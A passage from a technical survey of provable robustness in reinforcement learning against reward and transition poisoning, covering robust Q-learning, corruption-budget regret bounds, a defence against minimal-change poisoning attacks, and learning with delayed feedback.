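- In task B, the true reward is 10 in 1% of steps and 0 in the rest. The attacker replaces some rewards with others drawn from the same distribution, which changes nothing.

In both tasks, the learner observes 99% zeros and 1% tens, but the true average reward is 0 in task A and 0.1 in task B. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the tasks. At γ = 0.99, the true values are 0 and 10, so the error in one of the tasks is at least 5. The gap of 0.1 between the averages is √ε, because the standard deviation in task B is almost 1.

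The lower bound depends on random variation in the true rewards. If a pair always gives the same true reward, as in the ten-reward example, the learner can take the median of that pair's reward history. Once the history is long enough, more than half the rewards in it are genuine, so the median equals the true reward and the corruption term disappears.

### BR-Async-Q and rarely visited pairs

The lower bound contains no factor of 1/λ, but the guarantee for Robust Async-Q does. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, closed this gap in July 2026 with an algorithm called BR-Async-Q. It also protects against an attacker who falsifies the next state in a transition. The learner divides its data into batches and updates the table once per batch:

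1. At the start of the batch, it freezes the table.
2. For each pair it visits, it stores the observed reward and the look-ahead value, which is the highest Q-value in the observed next state.
3. At the end of the batch, it computes the trimmed mean of each pair's rewards and clips the result to a threshold.
4. It clips the look-ahead values to a known range and averages them.
5. It moves every entry in the table about halfway towards the reward estimate plus γ times the look-ahead estimate.

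There are few batches. With a million steps and γ = 0.5, the theorem prescribes 56.

The table compares the bounds of the three algorithms. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards.

| | Robust synchronous Q-learning | Robust Async-Q | BR-Async-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs observed at each step | All | One | One |
| Choice of steps with false rewards | By the attacker, up to a fraction ε | By chance | By chance |
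| Table update | All pairs, every step | Visited pair, every step | All pairs, once per batch |
| Statistical term | 1 / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √T) | 1 / (λ^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T) | 1 / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √(λT)) |
| Reward-corruption term | √ε / (1 − γ) | √ε / (λ(1 − γ)) | √ε / (1 − γ) |

In the proof for Robust Async-Q, the factor of 1/λ comes from adding up errors over time. The proof allows for a new error at every step, but old errors shrink only when the learner revisits the state-action pair, which may be rare. BR-Async-Q waits until every pair has enough data and then updates them all together, so new errors are added at the same rate as old ones shrink. The reward-corruption term for BR-Async-Q matches the lower bound in its dependence on ε, γ and σ.

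The extra factor may come from a loose proof rather than a weakness of the algorithm, so it does not prove that Robust Async-Q does worse on rarely visited pairs. Maity and Mitra attribute the difference to the high variance of updates that use a single sample, but they did not compare the two algorithms experimentally. Rare visits also affect BR-Async-Q, because they increase the statistical term and the length of each batch.

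False next states add a term of order ε/(1 − γ)² to the bound. The dependence on ε is better than for false rewards because the range of the learner's table is known. If the learner clips every look-ahead value to that range, each false value can move the average by at most the width of the range divided by the number of values, so all the false values together can move it by about ε times the width. But the range is wide when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and 1% of both rewards and next states false, the next-state term is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, while the reward term is 0.1 × 100 = 10, again ignoring constants.

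The same clipping would work for rewards if the designer knew their range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, false values could shift the average by only about 0.01. This is consistent with the lower bound, which relies on rare rewards that grow larger as ε shrinks. But it weakens Maity and Mitra's argument in the 2024 paper that an error of order √ε is probably unavoidable even for rewards with a known bound. For such rewards, clipping has the better guarantee when ε is small.

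### Simulations on small tasks

In the 250-pair task, Maity and Mitra set γ to 0.7 and falsified 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of rewards by subtracting 10,000. They report the results as curves averaged over 100 runs. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while Robust Async-Q settled near the correct values.

An attack on 0.1% of rewards predictably lowers the average reward by 10 and every value by about 33. At 1%, values fall by about 333, although no true value in this task exceeds 34. But the attack affects all pairs equally, so in the long run it does not change which action has the highest average value. These runs are therefore better evidence about the accuracy of the values than about the agent's choices.

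Maity and Mitra also used three standard test environments in which the attack targets a particular outcome:

- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a frozen grid without falling into a hole. The attacker sometimes replaces the reward for reaching the goal with a large negative number.
- In CliffWalking, the attacker sometimes replaces the penalty of −100 for stepping off a cliff with a large positive number.
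- In Taxi, the attacker sometimes replaces the reward of 20 for delivering a passenger with a large negative number.

The probability of falsification was 10%, 20% or 30%, and training lasted 80,000 or 90,000 episodes. In CliffWalking and Taxi, Maity and Mitra tested the agents by freezing the table and letting them act with true rewards, since scores based on falsified rewards would have been misleading. The robust versions came closer to the best clean performance than ordinary Q-learning did, but the text gives no final scores.

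These falsification rates are too high for the proof. In the 2026 versions of the trimmed mean, the share of data beyond each cut-off is at least 12ε, which would be 120% at ε = 0.1. In their later paper, Maity and Mitra acknowledge an implicit limit, which works out to an ε of at most about 8%. The simulated learners must therefore have used different cut-offs at the higher rates, so their success is encouraging but does not test the algorithm in the theorem.

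The simulations of BR-Async-Q have a similar problem. The task had 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. In the main comparison, the attacker falsified rewards by subtracting a million from them and falsified next states by replacing them with random ones. At low rates of falsification and at 20%, BR-Async-Q again settled near the correct values, while ordinary Q-learning did not.

Another test used batches of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps. If it used the same task, there were 4,000 pairs, and a batch of 1,000 steps could reach at most a quarter of them. The algorithm sets the estimates for an unvisited pair to zero, so it would have pulled most of the table towards zero after each batch. For a task of this size, the theorem requires batches of more than 2.5 million steps.

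Under attack, the only baseline is undefended Q-learning. A learner that clips rewards to a plausible range would have been a stronger baseline. In FrozenLake without random noise, for example, clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 would turn each false goal reward into 0. Even if 30% of goal rewards were false, reaching the goal would still earn 0.7 on average, and the agent would prefer it to any other outcome.

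In another simulation, which had no attacker but occasional extreme rewards, Robust Async-Q remained stable while ordinary Q-learning became much less accurate.

### How realistic the assumptions are

All three proofs need a finite table, which rules out deep Q-networks. Maity and Mitra (2025) describe a robust version of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of one given policy and does not search for the best one. Their version represents values as a weighted sum of features, so it does not need a table entry for every state. It bounds the average squared error instead of the largest error, and it requires known limits on the mean and variance of the rewards. The proof also depends on the update being linear. The maximum in the Q-learning update is not linear, so the result does not extend to learning which actions are best.

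The learner must also know ε, or at least an upper limit on it. The guarantee no longer applies if the assumed value is too low, and it becomes looser if the value is too high. For example, if a designer assumes 4% when the true figure is 0.1%, the corruption term in the guarantee is more than six times as large as it needs to be. None of the three papers offers a way to measure ε in a system under attack, where the attacker has a strong incentive to hide it.

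The two 2026 proofs also make the strong assumption that a fixed policy collects the data and tries every action in every state with some minimum frequency. In many tasks, such a policy would almost never reach some states. The learner must know this frequency in advance to set its burn-in or batch length. Because the policy that collects the data does not improve during training, the proofs bound the error of the final table, not the regret.

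The assumption that each reward is corrupted independently matters most when the attacker is intelligent. Suppose the learner takes 100,000 steps and visits one state-action pair 500 times. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.01, about 5 of those 500 rewards are false, and the trimmed mean can handle them. An attacker who could choose any 1,000 of the 100,000 rewards could falsify all 500 with only half of its allowance, and the trimmed mean would then return whatever value the attacker wanted. Maity and Mitra acknowledge this limit, stating that the attacker in their model controls what to inject but not when.

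The 2024 proof lets the attacker choose when to falsify rewards, but this works only because every iteration supplies a reward for every state-action pair, so no pair's history can contain more than a fraction ε of false rewards. An agent that learns by acting lacks this protection, and an attacker who misassigns rewards can make far more than a small fraction of the agent's records false. If the attacker can choose when to falsify such an agent's rewards, a proof has to assume a limit on the total amount of falsification instead.

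## Proofs that assume a limit on the attacker's budget or aim

Some proofs assume a corruption budget C, which caps the total amount of falsification but lets the attacker use it at any time. Others set no budget but assume that the attacker wants the agent to learn one particular policy and changes the rewards as little as possible to achieve this.

### A bandit learner that recovers from early false rewards

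*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the budget for bandits. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the attacker sees every arm's true reward and the probability that the learner will pull it, but not which arm the learner will actually pull. The attacker may then change any of the rewards. The total corruption, C, grows each round by the largest change to any one arm's reward, so turning a 1 into a 0 in 50 rounds adds 50. One of the paper's motivating examples is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger an advert without clicking on it so that a competitor's advert looks better.

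The starting point is a standard method, active arm elimination. The learner pulls the arms in rotation and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. When one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner drops the lower arm for good. If two arms have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, this takes a few hundred pulls. An attacker who falsifies the rewards from just those pulls can make the learner drop the better arm and lose an average of 0.2 per round for the rest of training.

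Lykouris and colleagues make three changes:

1. **Wider intervals.** A budget of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the width of each interval. With C = 50, the addition is 0.5 after 100 pulls and 0.005 after 10,000.
2. **A slow copy.** Wide intervals delay every decision, even if nobody attacks. The learner therefore runs a fast copy of the method with ordinary intervals and, in a random 1/C of the rounds, a slow copy with slightly wider ones. The attacker can't tell in advance which copy will act, so on average only about one unit of its budget reaches the slow copy. Any arm that the slow copy drops, the fast copy must drop too.
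3. **Many copies.** If C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies, where T is the number of rounds. Copy number ℓ acts with probability 2^−ℓ. The sixth copy acts in one round out of 64, so it can cope with a budget of about 64. Each copy can overrule all the faster ones.

The fast copies soon settle on the arm that looks best, and the slower ones correct them later if the early rewards were false. The regret grows in proportion to C, and the learner does not need C as an input.

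But the bound is much weaker when the learner doesn't know C. For the arms with averages of 0.7 and 0.5, a million rounds, C = 100 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 600, leaving out constants, if the learner knows C and uses only the wider intervals. For the many-copies method, it is over 300,000, which is more than the 200,000 that the learner would lose by pulling the worse arm every time. The proof guarantees nothing useful in this case, although the method may do much better in practice.

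No method can avoid a loss proportional to C. Lykouris and colleagues give a simple argument with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average.

### Why elimination fails over many steps

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach from bandits to tasks with many states. The attacker can replace both the rewards and the transition probabilities of an episode, and C is the number of episodes it corrupts. An episode adds one to C whether the attacker changes one reward slightly or rewrites the whole episode.

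Elimination does badly here even without an attacker. The paper's example is a combination lock, in which the agent must choose the one correct action at each of H steps and any mistake leads to a dead end. Only the complete sequence earns a reward, which is 1. Until the agent finds it, every action looks equally good, so an elimination method eliminates no actions and keeps choosing at random. With 4 actions and 10 steps, it finds the combination about once in a million episodes. The theorem implies an expected regret of at least 32,768 over the first 262,144 episodes.

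Most learners for such tasks rely instead on optimism, adding a bonus to the estimated value of any action they have rarely tried and taking the action with the highest total. In the lock, an optimistic learner moves towards whatever it has not yet tested and finds the combination far sooner. However, false rewards can easily mislead it, and it never formally rules out an action, so a cautious copy of the learner has no eliminated actions to pass on to a faster one.

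Lykouris and colleagues combine the two approaches. Each copy of the learner calculates an upper and a lower estimate of every action's value. It rules out any action whose upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate, and the next faster copy chooses optimistically among the remaining actions.

Different copies also visit different states, so a cautious copy that always follows its own policy may never reach the states where a fast copy makes mistakes. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more cautious copy partway through an episode. That copy continues from a state the fast copy reached and learns the right action there.

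Leaving out the numbers of states and actions, the length of an episode and logarithms, the regret is of order

(1 + C) × min(√T, G) + C²,

where G, the gap complexity, is small when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. The bound is useful only if C is below about √T.

The same paper contains a much simpler and sometimes better method, in which the learner runs a single optimistic copy and enlarges its bonuses to allow for a fixed number of false episodes. For 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, this method can allow for up to 158 false episodes with a regret of order √(10 × 4 × 1,000,000), or about 6,300. With the same number of false episodes, the √T version of the main algorithm's bound is about a million. Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that their main algorithm has no advantage in this worst case. It does have an advantage when G is small and few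 episodes are false, because its regret then grows only with the logarithm of T.

### From a multiplied to an added cost

In the 2019 bound, C multiplies √T, so each false episode raises the bound by an amount that grows with T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) adds the effect of corruption to the √T term instead of multiplying the two. It also replaces the count of false episodes with two budgets that measure the size of the changes. The reward budget sums, over all steps, the largest change to the reward of any state-action pair. The transition budget does the same for transition probabilities. An attacker who alters many episodes slightly therefore uses little of its budget.

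Their main algorithm treats each complete policy as an arm of a bandit. It builds on a bandit method by Anupam Gupta, Tomer Koren and Kunal Talwar that never drops an arm permanently. Arms that look bad still get occasional trials, so a good arm can recover from early false rewards.

If the attacker must choose what to falsify before seeing which policy the learner has drawn, the performance loss from corruption is the sum of the reward and transition budgets, multiplied by one plus the transition budget. When only rewards are falsified, this equals the reward budget. A second algorithm handles an attacker who sees each action before deciding what to falsify, but the loss is then the square of the combined budget.

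Neither algorithm is practical. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode has 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60, and Chen and colleagues call their exploration method computationally inefficient.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the squared term with an algorithm that a computer can run efficiently. Its regret is of order

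min(1/Δ, √T) + C,

where T is now the number of episodes. The gap Δ is the difference in expected reward per episode between the best policy and the second-best. If these earn 0.9 and 0.8, Δ is 0.1 and 1/Δ is 10, whereas √T is 1,000 for a million episodes. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and √T applies.

Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1. To measure the corruption in an episode, they consider each state-action pair's expected reward plus the value of the next state, find the largest error that the corruption causes in this sum for any pair, and multiply that error by the number of steps. If the attacker changes only rewards, an episode adds at most 1 to the total corruption C.

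The learner doesn't need to know C because it tests different guesses against one another:

1. It sets up several copies of a robust learner. Each assumes a different budget, and each guess is twice the one before.
2. In each episode, it picks one copy at random. The copies with low guesses act most often because they learn fastest if their guess is right.
3. It compares the rewards that the copies have earned, after adjusting for how often each has acted. The comparison leaves a margin for the attacker's influence on these rewards.
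4. If a copy with a higher guess does clearly better than one with a lower guess, the attacker must have spent more than the lowest guess. The learner discards the lowest guess and starts again with the rest.

This procedure gives regret of order √T + C. To replace √T with 1/Δ, Wei and colleagues add a stage in which the learner identifies the policy that is probably best. It then compares this policy with a robust learner that may use any other policy, and returns to the first stage with a higher guess if the results do not fit.

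The table gives the bounds when both rewards and transitions may be false. The last two columns assume T = 1,000,000 and leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the task. The largest possible regret is 1,000,000 if the total reward in each episode is at most 1.

| | What C measures | Regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, 2019 | Number of false episodes | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
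| Chen and colleagues | Size of all changes to rewards and transition probabilities | √T + C² | 11,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | Size of all changes to expected rewards and next-state values | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Because the papers measure C differently, the table shows how the cost grows but does not compare the algorithms under an identical attack.

It also overstates the progress against reward poisoning alone. The bound for Chen's main algorithm has no squared term when the transitions are genuine. Wei and colleagues also list an earlier algorithm by Tiancheng Jin and colleagues whose bound is of order √T + C or better when only the rewards are false. Most of the difficulty in this line of work comes from false transitions.

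### Limits of the budget bounds

The bounds describe how regret grows in the long run, and the constants they leave out can be very large. For the bound with 1/Δ, Wei and colleagues use a constant of more than four million when T is a million. The part of the bound that does not depend on C then exceeds two million, twice the largest possible regret. None of the four budget papers discussed so far reports an experiment showing how the algorithms perform over a realistic amount of training.

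Most of these algorithms also depend on hiding their random choices from the attacker. A cautious copy that acts in one episode out of 64 faces about 1/64 of the falsification only if the attacker doesn't know when it is acting. An attacker who sees each action before changing the reward, like the one Zhang and colleagues describe, may work out which copy is in control and save its budget for the cautious ones. The second algorithm by Chen and colleagues allows for such an attacker, which is why it loses more reward.

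A budget bound is most reassuring when C stays small as training continues. If an attacker can falsify 1% of all episodes indefinitely, C is about T/100. The regret then grows in proportion to T, and the agent may keep losing about 0.01 per episode, or more once the constants are included. That loss may be tolerable, but the attacker in the Atari experiments interfered at every step, and the bound gives no guarantee against such an attacker. Even if the learner doesn't need to know C, its designer can't use it to find out how large C was.

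The guarantees are also weaker when there are too many states to list. In linear MDPs, which rely on known features instead of a table, Wei and colleagues achieve regret of order √T + C only with a computationally inefficient algorithm. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T). For a million episodes and C = 100, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,100.

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, study agents that learn a model of how their environment behaves and use it to choose actions. They also prove a regret bound of order √T + C, but it does not protect against false rewards because they assume that the agent already knows the true rewards and that the attacker falsifies only the transitions. They measure the attacker's budget by adding up the relative changes in transition probabilities, and they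 assume the attacker cannot make impossible transitions possible.

The defence gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar situations. One false observation has little effect among a thousand similar ones, but it could determine the model's prediction for a state that the agent has seen only once. The right weights depend on C. If C is unknown, the designer has to choose a tolerance in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds it. A tolerance of order √T reduces performance only slightly when there is no attack.

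Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for linear MDPs. For tasks with d features and H steps, every algorithm, even one that knows C, has an expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 on some task if training is long enough. For H = 10, d = 5 and C = 100, the bound is 50. Together with the example of two identical-looking arms, this result shows that some regret in proportion to C is unavoidable whether the attacker falsifies transitions or rewards.

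### An attacker who makes the smallest possible change

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker has chosen a target policy and makes the smallest change to the rewards that gives this policy the highest score by at least a fixed margin ε. It puts no limit on the amount of falsification. In this part of the section, ε is this margin, not the corruption fraction. A policy's score is its expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards.

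The attacker knows the whole task and falsifies the reward function before the agent plans. The agent knows the transition probabilities but sees only the false rewards. An undefended agent adopts the attacker's target policy, because the attacker has made it the best policy under the false rewards.

A task with one state and three actions shows how the defence works. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C. The attacker wants the agent to choose B, with B's reward appearing at least 0.2 higher than the others. The smallest change that achieves this is to lower A by 0.6 and raise B by 0.6.

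| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rewards after the smallest change | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose the agent knows that the margin is 0.2 and sees that B is best, so B must be the target. B leads A by exactly 0.2, which suggests that the attacker pushed A and B apart until the lead was just large enough. B leads C by 0.3, more than the attacker needed, so the attacker had no reason to change C. The true rewards must therefore be 0.4 + x for A, 0.6 − x for B and 0.3 for C, where x is unknown but not negative, and is zero if nobody changed the rewards.

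The agent now chooses the policy with the best worst-case score. If it chose B more often than A, a large enough x would make its true score arbitrarily low. If it chooses A at least as often as B, the worst case is x = 0, where the true rewards equal the observed ones. The best such policy chooses A and B half the time each. Its true score is 0.5 whatever x is, because x raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount. An undefended agent would score 0, and an agent that knew the true rewards would score 1.

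With several states, the agent compares the target policy with every policy that differs from it in the action for a single state. It collects those alternatives that the target policy beats by exactly ε. An occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Let ψ† be the occupancy measure of the target policy and ψ_i that of alternative i. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards R are possible, given the observed rewards R̂, exactly when

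R = R̂ + Σ x_i (ψ_i − ψ†), with every x_i ≥ 0.

The difference ψ_i − ψ† appears because a policy's score is the sum, over state-action pairs, of its occupancy measure times the reward. To widen the target policy's lead over alternative i with the smallest total change, the attacker must move the rewards in the direction ψ† − ψ_i. The agent can move the rewards back along this direction, but it doesn't know how far the attacker moved them.

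The true score of any policy with occupancy measure ψ is therefore

observed score + Σ x_i × overlap_i,

where overlap_i is the product of ψ and ψ_i − ψ†, again pair by pair and added up. A negative overlap would let the attacker make the true score as low as it likes. The defence consequently finds the policy with the highest observed score among those with no negative overlap. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Such a policy always exists if the agent knows ε.

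Since the x_i and the overlaps are never negative, the true score is at least as high as the score the agent calculates from the false rewards. The agent can compute this guaranteed minimum before it acts, without seeing a true reward.

A guaranteed minimum doesn't always make the defence worthwhile, because the minimum may be low. Banihashem and colleagues prove an upper bound on the defended agent's loss in terms of the undefended agent's loss, provided that every overlap is at least as large for the defence policy as for the target policy. Otherwise, the defended agent may do worse than the undefended one in the worst case. The condition always holds in tasks with one state. With several states, it can fail when changing one action would lead the target policy to spend even more time in the states where it already spends most of its time.

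The paper illustrates the defence on a chain of four states in which the agent moves in its intended direction 90% of the time. The best policy has a true score of 0.34, and the defence policy has 0.03. The figure caption lists the target policy's score as −0.42 under the false rewards and 0.11 under the true ones. But the caption also describes 0.03 as a significant improvement, which makes sense only if the target policy's two scores are swapped. If the target policy's true score is −0.42, the defence recovers about 60% of the score lost to the attack. One small example can't show how often the defence would do as well elsewhere.

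### When the agent misjudges the attacker

In practice, the agent is unlikely to know the margin, so Banihashem and colleagues let it assume an upper limit. In the chain example, it assumes 0.2 when the true value is 0.1.

If the assumed limit is even slightly too low, the defence gives no protection. Suppose the agent in the three-action task assumes that the attacker's margin is at most 0.1. An attacker with that margin would have stopped once B led A by 0.1. The actual lead is 0.2, so the agent concludes that nobody has changed the rewards and chooses B, as the attacker intended.

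A limit that is too high does harm only if there has been no attack. After an attack, the agent can read the margin from the smallest lead in the false rewards, because the attacker stops when its target policy leads the closest alternatives by exactly that margin. But every set of rewards with a single best policy has some smallest lead, and the defended agent will treat it as a sign of tampering even when the rewards are genuine. If the rewards 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 were genuine, the agent would still divide its choices between A and B and score 0.5 instead of 0.6.

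A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. Suppose the attacker lowers A to 0.1 instead of 0.4 and again raises B to 0.6. By the paper's measure, this attack is only about 27% larger. B now leads A by 0.5 and C by 0.3. An agent given the intended margin of 0.2 finds no lead of that size, so it accepts the rewards as genuine and chooses B. An agent that relies on the smallest lead infers that the attacker may have changed C, and divides its choices between B and C. It calculates a score of 0.45, but its true score is 0.15, so even the guaranteed minimum is wrong.

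An attacker who knows about the defence could therefore defeat it with a slightly larger change to the rewards. The guarantee is useful if something outside the learner's control, such as a detector that reacts to large changes, forces the attacker to make the smallest change possible. Even then, the guarantee requires the attacker to calculate that change exactly. Random noise in the observed rewards would also obscure the leads the agent relies on. Banihashem and colleagues allow a small tolerance when they compare leads, but only for rounding errors.

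### Tasks that are hard to poison

Some attacks fail whatever the learner does, because they require larger reward changes than the attacker can make. In the three-action task, A leads B by 1. If the attacker must keep each change below 0.5, it can't make B look better than A. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' certificate, whose threshold, in a task with no future rewards (γ = 0), is half the smallest lead. To make B lead A by 0.2, the attacker must lower A's reward by 0.6 and raise B's by 0.6.

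The same calculation helps explain why a total budget limits an attacker. To a bandit learner that keeps sampling all three arms, B appears better than A by 0.2 only while the attacker keeps falsifying their rewards. This uses 0.6 of the budget per round, so a budget of 60 lasts 100 rounds. After that, genuine rewards gradually outweigh the false ones. An elimination learner is vulnerable because it may drop A within those 100 rounds and never sample it again.

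The structure of a task can also protect it, as in some of the linear MDPs that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study. Suppose three arms have the feature values 1, 2 and 3, and the learner fits a straight line to the rewards. Whatever rewards the attacker reports, the line is highest at 1 or 3, unless it is flat and all the arms tie, so the attacker can never make the middle arm look better than both of the others. But the attacker can tilt the line the wrong way and make the worst arm look best, so resistance to one target does not imply resistance to another.

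## Proofs for feedback that arrives late

If true rewards arrive late but with labels the learner can trust, the learner only has to choose actions while some results are missing. Theorists have proved bounds for this problem that hold even when an adversary chooses the delays, although most of these bounds assume limits on what the adversary knows.

### Updating when feedback arrives

Most of this research uses losses instead of rewards. A reward of r between 0 and 1 corresponds to a loss of 1 − r. In an adversarial bandit, an adversary can choose any sequence of losses, so they need not vary around fixed averages. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the single arm that would have had the lowest total loss. The adversary sets the true losses of each arm but does not falsify what the learner observes.

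The basic method has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm at random according to its current probabilities. It files the round number, the arm and the probability with which it picked that arm.
2. It keeps playing, using only the results that have arrived.
3. When a labelled loss arrives, the learner looks up the matching record and updates its estimate for that arm.

The learner sees few results from arms it rarely picks, so it divides each loss by the probability the arm had when the learner picked it. If that probability was 0.1 and the loss was 0.5, the learner counts the loss as 0.5/0.1 = 5 to make up for the rounds in which it picked something else. If the probability had risen to 0.4 by the time the loss arrived and the learner divided by 0.4 instead, it would count the loss as only 1.25, too little to make up for those rounds.

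### Why the cost depends on outstanding results

A common way to set the probabilities is exponential weights, which gives each arm a weight of e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a learning rate. The derivation is simplest if the learner eventually sees the losses of all A arms in every round. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, use an argument that compares the learner with an imaginary one, which has no delays and also sees the current round's losses in advance:

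1. The imaginary learner's regret is at most (ln A)/η.
2. If m earlier results are outstanding, the real learner lacks m + 1 results that the imaginary one has. Each can multiply an arm's weight by e^(−η) at the lowest, so the real learner loses at most η(m + 1) more in that round.
3. A result that arrives d rounds late is outstanding for d rounds. Over all T rounds, the values of m therefore add up to the total delay Λ, and the extra loss is at most η(T + Λ).

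The regret is at most (ln A)/η + η(T + Λ), which equals 2√((T + Λ) ln A) with the best choice of η. For two arms and 10,000 rounds without delay, the bound is about 167. If every result is eight rounds late, Λ is 80,000 and the bound triples to about 500, which is only 5% of the largest possible regret.

When the learner sees only the loss of the arm it picked, the standard bound is of order √(AT + Λ). *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a lower bound of order √(AT) + √(Λ ln A), so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

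A simple attack shows where the square root comes from. With a total delay of about 80,000, an adversary can hide every result from the first 400 rounds until all 400 are over. The learner can only guess, as with the two identical-looking arms in the budget proofs, and loses 200 on average. To hide the results for twice as many rounds, the adversary needs four times as much total delay.

Lancewicki and colleagues also describe a cruder method that runs several copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation. With delays of up to eight rounds, nine copies are enough, because each copy's last result has arrived by its next turn. But the number of copies depends on the longest delay, so one result arriving thousands of rounds late would require thousands of copies. Updating on arrival avoids this problem.

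### Late feedback in tasks with changing states

In an adversarial Markov decision process, the transition probabilities stay the same, but the adversary can choose new losses for every episode. Lancewicki and colleagues were the first to bound regret for such tasks with delayed feedback. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, improved the bound, and Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, improved its dependence on the number of states. The model of Kulkarni and colleagues works as follows:

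- Before training starts, an oblivious adversary fixes the losses of all K episodes and a delay d_k for each episode k.
- During episode k, the learner immediately sees the states it visits and the actions it takes, but not the losses.
- At the end of episode k + d_k, the learner receives the losses for every step of episode k and knows which episode they belong to. If training ends first, they never arrive.

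The total delay Λ is the sum of the d_k, so it is measured in episodes, not steps. A labelled loss that arrives eight steps late but within the same episode adds nothing to Λ, because the learner changes its policy only between episodes. The eight-step delays in the Pong experiments would have been almost harmless to such a learner if the rewards had kept their labels.

Changing states make the problem harder because the learner has to estimate how often its policy visits each state. For example, a policy might reach a certain state and action in one episode out of 20, with a total loss of 3 from then on. To get the average right, the learner should record 3 × 20 = 60 in that episode and 0 in the others. But it does not know how often the policy reaches this pair, so earlier methods estimate the frequency from past episodes, which the learner played with different policies.

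Kulkarni and colleagues instead count how many later episodes pass before the learner returns to the pair. The learner's policy has changed in the meantime, so the algorithm accepts each later episode with a probability that corrects for the change, and on average it accepts half of them. The wait in the example is therefore about 40 episodes, which the algorithm halves to get 20.

Until the count is complete, the algorithm treats the loss as late feedback, even if the environment delivered it immediately. Kulkarni and colleagues developed this deliberate delay for tasks without late feedback and found that it did not worsen the order of the regret. If the environment also delays the losses, the algorithm starts counting later.

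The following table gives the bounds for a learner that sees only the losses on its own path. H is the number of steps in an episode, A is the number of actions, and S is the number of states, with a state counted once for each step at which it can occur. The table uses the common notation of Kulkarni and colleagues and omits constants, logarithms and terms that grow with neither K nor Λ.

| | Cost of learning | Cost of delay |
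|---|---|---|
| Lancewicki and colleagues | S√A × K^(2/3) | H² Λ^(2/3) |
| Jin and colleagues | HS√(AK) | H(SA)^(1/4) √Λ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | H^2.5 √(SAK) | H³ √Λ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H√(SAK) | H√Λ |

The most recent bound has the best dependence on the number of states, S, but a worse dependence on episode length, H. Its learning term is smaller than that of Jin and colleagues only if S exceeds H³, and its delay term is smaller only if the number of state-action pairs, SA, exceeds H⁸. For episodes of ten steps, the first condition requires more than 1,000 states and the second requires more than 100 million state-action pairs.

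The full theorem also contains a term of order H⁴S²A. With H = 10, S = 1,000 and A = 4, this is 40 billion. The loss in an episode is at most 10, so the guarantee is uninformative for the first four billion episodes, even ignoring the constants.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear MDPs with d features. The bound is of order d³H⁴√K + d^1.5 H³√Λ, and it is the first of order √K + √Λ for such tasks that does not require a simulator.

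Feedback that arrives extremely late needs separate treatment, because a few long delays can make Λ very large. The algorithm ignores the losses of any episode whose feedback is delayed by more than about √Λ/H episodes. With Λ = 1,000,000 and H = 10, this cap is 100 episodes, and at most about 9,900 episodes can exceed it. Each ignored episode adds at most 10 to the regret, so together they add at most about 99,000, well within the delay term of 1,000,000.

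This model therefore allows an adversary to withhold the losses of whole episodes permanently, if it chooses them in advance. The model does not cover an attacker who removes single rewards from an episode.

The learner also has to see its own path without delay. Lancewicki and colleagues cover the case where it sees its path late too, and Kulkarni and colleagues leave that case for future work.

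### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Some learners start with a policy that their operators trust, such as a standard medical treatment, and should perform almost as well as that policy while they experiment. Delayed feedback makes this difficult, because a learner may repeat a harmful experiment many times before the first bad result arrives.

Hu and colleagues address this problem for adversarial bandits with Prudent-Banker, an algorithm that assumes labelled feedback and an oblivious adversary. The baseline must give every arm a probability of at least q, because a learner that almost never departed from a single-arm baseline would have too little data to discover a better arm.

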